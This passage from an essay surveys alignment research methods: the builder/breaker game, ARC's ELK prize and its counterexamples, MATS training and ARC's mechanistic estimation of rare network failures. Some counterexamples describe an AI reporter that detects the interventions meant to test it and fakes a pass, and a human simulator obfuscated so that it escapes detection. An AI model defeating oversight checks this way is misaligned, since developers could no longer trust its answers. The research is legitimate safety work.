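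In the vault example, the AI that chooses actions searches for whatever will win approval, so Shlegeris's first reason applies to it. Christiano and colleagues' reason for assuming the worst about the training process that chooses a reporter is more like the cryptographer's, because that process isn't trying to fool anyone. Someone deciding whether to use a particular system would also want to know how often training goes wrong.

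### The dispute over speculative dangers

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes a version of the game that accounts for probability. The builder may argue that a plan will probably work, as long as the argument states every assumption. The breaker then looks for assumptions that are less likely to hold than the builder needs, and for cases where the assumptions hold but the outcome is still bad. In Demski's example, a plan needs at least one coin to come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. With ten coins this happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often, but with billions of coins the builder can ignore it. An unlikely counterexample can still matter if it suggests many others like it, since together they may be likely.

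In the comments, TurnTrout objects that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example is a network trained first by imitation, then with rewards for approaching a diamond. The breaker worries that the network will learn to care about the reward process itself. TurnTrout conjectures that the network doesn't start with a detailed model of its own training. If so, the early rewards might teach it to care about diamonds, and it might never come to care about the reward process. He admits that this argument may fail, but he often sees people conclude that simple reinforcement learning obviously won't work when they could ask which training conditions would make the worry true and run experiments to find out.

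Demski replies that the builder can answer the breaker with this sort of argument, and that the builder's next move can be to test an assumption if it is testable. He admits he is biased against such experiments, because he doesn't see how to generalise with high confidence from today's systems to much more capable ones. He thinks of the game as a search in which people should return to abandoned ideas when the alternatives look worse. TurnTrout accepts that he was criticising the game as he remembers people playing it, and may not have described its ideal form.

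They still disagree about simplicity. TurnTrout expects early training to build simple features, which then steer what the network learns later. Demski says most of his worry would be resolved by a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out networks that model their own training. He doubts the obvious measures do this, because the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe.

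Demski's reply defends his own version of the game better than it defends ARC's. Under ARC's worst-case standard, the builder can't dismiss a plausible case as unlikely, so TurnTrout's objection still applies unless the aim is only to find out whether a fully general solution exists.

### Working habits

Xu ends with some habits for all four modes, including courage. If the search for a counterexample leads to a tedious calculation, he thinks the theorist should often just do it. He quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos's description of how John von Neumann handled this. When von Neumann met an infinite series that sent others looking for an easier example, he would cheerfully recognise it as a theta function and carry on.

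Before starting a calculation, though, the theorist should ask what they hope to learn from it. This is compatible with courage, since von Neumann already knew what he wanted from his series. Xu thinks unguided exploration is seldom very useful, and would go to great lengths, though not any length, to avoid whatever "smells like philosophy". When there are several possible next steps, he prefers breadth-first search, trying each a little before following any one to the end. Ideas from one direction often help in another, and the theorist spends less time in dead ends.

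Xu also wants theorists to be able to point, within days or weeks, to particular examples or algorithms that bring the goal closer. A feeling of understanding more doesn't count as progress unless it is based on some of these. Ideally, the theorist knows exactly what kind of object they are looking for and has a formal list of its requirements, as someone does when looking for a proof of a stated theorem. They can then use any method to find it.

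It is hard to reach that point without leaving out part of the problem. Friedl and colleagues define ELK formally, but they assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This assumption removes the mismatch between human and AI concepts, which was the focus of Christiano and colleagues' report. tsvibt warns that researchers who discuss only tidy mathematical or empirical questions will be searching only where it is easy to look. For the same reason, tsvibt suggests that a chess-playing AI may be too unlike a mind to teach us much about minds, whereas Xu lists the chess engine Stockfish among his test cases.

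### Darwin's voyage and the limits of the advice

The longest critical comment on *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* argues that Xu's habits would have ruled out some of the best science. Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle*, "basically just for fun" in the commenter's words, and noticed on the voyage that animals differ gradually along a continent. Faraday did many of his electrical experiments because they seemed interesting, and Maxwell later built on them. The commenter also disputes the demand for steady progress. By their account, Darwin spent about a year and a half trying to explain why species change. He understood early how breeders select animals, but for about a year he had little to show beyond reading, notes and conversations with breeders. Then he read Malthus and saw how selection could happen in nature.

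We can't tell from these famous successes how many people explored just as freely and found nothing. But the successes do show that a week without a new example or algorithm isn't strong evidence that someone is stuck.

Xu partly answers this in his opening disclaimer, which says that he is describing one way to do one type of research. An alignment theorist who wants an algorithm for ELK already has a task, while Darwin boarded the *Beagle* without one. The commenter acknowledges the disclaimer but worries that readers will have forgotten it by the end of a long list of tips. Xu also invites the comparison by writing that his description will apply to "many possible endeavors" and by comparing designing an algorithm to discovering a law of nature.

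Readers from other fields found the advice narrower than the title suggests. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, someone with a background in social science described a thesis on whether machine guns helped insurgents more than the forces fighting them. There was no clean pair of historical cases to compare, so its author had to argue from imagined battles and imperfect case studies, and no single counterexample could settle the question. Another reader replied that the post mainly applies to mathematical theory.

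The timescale may not apply even in mathematics. A reader asked whether days or weeks would suit computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, but nobody answered. Tao's account, which Xu quotes, suggests that the answer depends on what counts as progress. One stage alone lasts "a few years", but if a mathematician solves a toy case along the way, Xu would count that as progress.

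## How the method has been taught and what ARC has done with it

The method has been taught in Alignment 201, an advanced course that Richard Ngo compiled, and at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The course's ELK unit, BlueDot's *Unit 6*, assigns the ELK report and the rules of a contest in which members of the public played builder against ARC. MATS turned the game into a workshop. Xu's essay is not included in the ELK unit or in the *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, a reading list from winter 2023–24.

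### The Game Tree of Alignment

In the summer of 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had about 15 MATS participants play the Game Tree of Alignment. In a single Google document, they wrote a giant nested list of alignment strategies, how each strategy fails, ways to patch each failure, and how each patch fails. If a strategy relied on an assumption, they were to look for evidence for and against it. Wentworth expects the tree to quickly become too large for the players to handle, at which point they should look for bottlenecks that recur on many branches and merge them.

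Wentworth writes in *MATS Models* (2022) that he found the result "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He thinks a dedicated red team and better organisation would help, and suggests sticky notes on a wall.

Wentworth argues that most newcomers waste years on dead ends and minor subproblems, and that playing many rounds of proposal and counterexample shows them sooner which obstacles recur. His main example is ontology identification, or matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which is also central to ELK. Christiano reached it within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends.

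That is one researcher's history, with no comparison group. Christiano might have reached the problem anyway, helped by what he had learned in those years. Wentworth also says that he and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, reached the same problem by very different paths, so the game can't be the only way to find it.

Two of Wentworth's other workshops train habits that Xu recommends. In one, a participant reads the abstract of an unfamiliar technical paper and invents a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complains that the example is too vague. Wentworth finds that almost everyone complains too little. In the other, one person turns an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture, and a partner asks for examples without adding ideas of their own. They then "wiggle" the example, changing whatever the mathematics allows, and check whether the intuition still holds.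 *MATS Models* was published before Xu's essay or within three weeks after it, since another post linked to it on 9 September 2022.

Wentworth had no idea whether the workshops taught these skills in a lasting way, though people reported getting a lot out of doing each one once. The training took three weeks, and he thought he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. By December 2024 he was more pessimistic. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that he has tried training people "to some extent" and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. He thinks people need to reach roughly the level of a physics postdoc.

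### Playing alone, and testing the moves

A person can also play both sides. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* asks the reader to write down a proposal for avoiding disaster from advanced AI, sometimes only a paragraph long, that seems to have a decent chance of working. The reader then takes its weakest part, makes it as detailed as possible, and looks for one or two flaws that break it. Once they have become a lot more pessimistic about the proposal, they fix it or start again.

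The exercise uses the example of an AI that only makes predictions. The breaker points out that six months later a rival company might build an AI that takes actions, and nothing in the proposal would prevent this. The builder then suggests asking the predictor which research programmes are dangerous and how to persuade people to stop them. If repeated patches make the plan too convoluted, the reader should scrap it.

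The breaker in the exercise is supposed to leave out far-fetched flaws, so the exercise is closer to Demski's version of the game than to ARC's worst-case standard. Its author noticed Demski's post only after writing the exercise, and heard about Wentworth's workshop even later. The author also recommends showing proposals to other people, since anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves.

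Wentworth's 2024 essay prompted a dispute about what a newcomer should do after finding the flaws. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and gets small but tangible results. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see his results, so in Wentworth's view the field fills with people working on easy problems.

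A commenter replied that Wentworth was far too confident that ELK and debate are hopeless. They argued that no theorem rules these approaches out, and that researchers who gave up at the first theoretical objection would never have run the experiments in which debate led to more truthful answers. The commenter praised Wentworth's game tree workshops and wanted more people to learn the game, but thought the skill alignment most lacked was turning the game's moves into experiments on the most advanced language models.

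ARC wants to know whether a method can work in every plausible case, and success in such experiments wouldn't show that. The commenter, however, wanted a mixture of imperfect methods that is good enough for the first very capable systems. For that purpose, a counterexample is a reason to find out how often the failure happens in practice.

### Learning the work at ARC

ARC also trains people through MATS. MATS scheduled its theory track for the ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and describes it as for people willing to work on problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the job. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists the ability to do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements" as essential for the ARC stream, because ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the correct formalisation or working on problems whose precise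 goal isn't clear. This is the work of Xu's first two modes, but here the ability to do it is an entry requirement, along with mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university.

The teaching resembles an apprenticeship. Fellows work in ARC's offices in Berkeley and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. They choose a project together, and most fellows work on several. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A project can be theoretical, such as inventing an algorithm to estimate some quantity, or involve clarifying a vague idea or testing ARC's algorithms in practice.

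Demski mentors another stream in the same track. He thinks an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Someone who excels at only one could still be an OK fit, but a philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle with proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are useful.

### The ELK prize

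ARC had opened its own game to the public in January 2022, when it offered prizes for ELK strategies. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants played the builder and ARC the breaker. ARC listed nine features of a hard test case, such as a predictor whose concepts could be arbitrarily far from human ones, and possible tampering that no later action would reveal. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled all nine, so that the breaker would need something new to defeat it. It didn't have to solve ELK. If ARC posted a further counterexample in the comments, later entries had to handle that too.

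Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) introduced the contest to a wider audience as a game to play. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and eight of them shared $70,000. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board.

By the end, ARC had paid out $274,000, including $1,000 for each of 24 honourable mentions. It had offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no prize was larger than $20,000. ARC reports that some entries contained tricks and counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The game may lead different people to the same ideas, as Wentworth hopes. But the entrants also had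 the same long report and the same counterexamples to avoid, which would make their ideas similar anyway.

One family of proposals tried to keep the reporter honest from the start. The developers train a series of increasingly strong predictors, each with a reporter that can differ only slightly from the previous one. For a very simple predictor, the direct translator may be the easiest reporter to learn, and a small update at each later step should then be enough to keep the reporter honest. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope about honesty learned early in training.

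The counterexample uses the Game of Life, where a predictor can track individual cells or larger moving objects. If the predictor has always used one method and begins to mix in the other, with very little weight at first, its predictions hardly change, but the direct translator immediately needs a whole new part to interpret the second method. If a human simulator is much simpler than that part, training will add the human simulator.

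Demski proposed checking the reporter by intervening on the predictor. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, such as whether the diamond is there. They rerun the later computation and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense together. A bad reporter can defeat this check by monitoring one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. It decodes any it finds as a message about which answer the developers wanted to change, then describes what a human would believe in that imaginary case. The smallest change then just writes this message, so the check passes without testing anything about the diamond.

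Another group of proposals relied on recognising a human simulator by how closely its workings resemble a model of human behaviour. The breaker responded with obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can tell how it works by reading it. A scrambled human simulator might still be simpler than the direct translator, and its workings would no longer resemble a model of human behaviour.

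ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards changed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### From questions to estimates

Much of ARC's recent work is about estimating how often a given network would do something catastrophic. Developers could run the network on many random inputs and count the catastrophes, but they would probably never see a very rare one.

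The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it just by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

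ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. A mechanistic estimate is based on a program's internal workings, without assuming that unobserved outputs resemble observed ones. Suppose the only information about a program's structure is a rough argument that its average output is 0, and the program then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. The mechanistic estimate still treats all the other inputs as averaging 0, so for *n*-bit inputs it is 100/2ⁿ.

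This seems much worse than sampling, so the estimator also gets an explanation of the program's structure. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1. A rough calculation puts the probability of a 1 at 50%, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact answer. If it has time to check only some of them, it assumes a 50% chance of a 1 for the rest.

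ARC's first statement of the principle failed because it required only that some short explanation exist for each network, and the explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, *c*, which ARC calls the context. The estimator must now give an answer for every context, and a short explanation can't contain them all.

Write *M*(*c*, *x*) for the network's output on context *c* and random input *x*, and *G*(*c*) for the estimate of its average over *x*. If sampling would use *k* runs, the estimator gets about the same computing time and must satisfy

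average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − average over *x* of *M*(*c*, *x*))² ≤ (1/*k*) × average over *c* of the variance over *x* of *M*(*c*, *x*)

The right-hand side is the error sampling would have. ARC conjectures only that its method can match sampling in general, but it expects the method to do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure to explain. A more practical version of the principle also requires that developers can find the explanation by building it up during training, in about the time training takes. ARC's evidence for the conjecture is mainly that it seems to hold in the examples tried so far and that nobody has found a convincing counterexample. ARC also has more abstract philosophical reasons.

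### Building up an estimator

ARC has tried to build general estimators from small cases, as Xu recommends. It had already tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs, and according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to simpler models. It found methods for estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of several random planes, how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* expresses all of these as averages of random products and applies the same general methods to them.

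ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and replaces negative results with zero. ARC starts with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve, so the input to a first-layer neuron also follows a bell curve. If that input has mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to a bell curve, and the same kind of calculation works. The small departures from a bell curve matter, so the algorithm also tracks them from layer to layer, using quantities called cumulants.

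The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows that for wide networks with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches a similar error about *n* times faster than sampling. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated the chance of an event to within 30% when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to be much use.

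But the algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper, and on a real computer it often takes longer than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised it for the hardware. Above all, it relies on random weights. Training can make specific departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm can't identify which ones to track. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

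When a reader asked why ARC didn't start with trained networks, an ARC researcher replied that the mess in a random network is still there after training, mixed with richer structure. Researchers who study trained networks often end by admitting that "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens", which makes it hard to tell whether the mess was the important part. The ARC researcher added that if random networks turn out to be impossible too, ARC wants to learn this soon and give up.

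### A contest with a score

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched a public contest to improve the estimator. Entrants write an algorithm that takes a random network's weights and estimates its average output using a limited amount of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling. The contest needs much less judgement than the ELK prize did, because a program can measure each entry's error. In this respect, the contest is close to Xu's ideal of a search with formal requirements.

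The best entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined variants of ARC's method with trained networks that took the method's estimates as input. ARC then raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32, a depth at which its algorithms struggle, and offered $50,000 for the next phase, with at least $100,000 to follow.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages entrants to use language models as much as they find helpful, partly as an experiment. Some of ARC's core problems now have scores that an AI can try to improve by trial and error. ARC isn't sure it will learn anything general from an algorithm written mostly by AI, so it also planned a prize for the algorithmic idea it liked best among those explained in technical reports. Language models seem to have helped with many warm-up entries, though ARC doesn't know how much.

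### What is still vague

The estimator is only one part of ARC's plan, which Mike Winer describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Developers would watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure. They would use these records to improve an estimate of how often the network will cause a catastrophe, and then train the network to lower that estimate.

ARC watches the training in response to obfuscation, which also defeated some of the ELK proposals. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a trained network could be scrambled this way, studying its weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched its structure form might still understand it.

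Winer acknowledges that much of this is vague. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its ideas about recording structure are "half-baked", which he attributes to ARC not fully understanding even one non-trivial example. He thinks good toy examples would help enormously, and he would take continued failure to find them as a very bad sign for the work. ARC has also spent very little time on what the AI should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

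ARC has made the least progress on the idea closest to ELK, which is to check whether a network gets a good result for the normal reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't even begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why networks perform well in the first place.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. His 2021 guess was higher, at 25–50%, but it was for a strategy with no plausible failure story, had no such deadline, and didn't require a method that works on real networks.

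Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have found both behaviours and explanations by hand. Training now finds far more complex behaviours automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano thinks the second bet is less likely than not to hold. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is now specific enough to refute.

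ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work, and Christiano wants to automate more of it as fast as possible. He is hiring someone to lead that effort.
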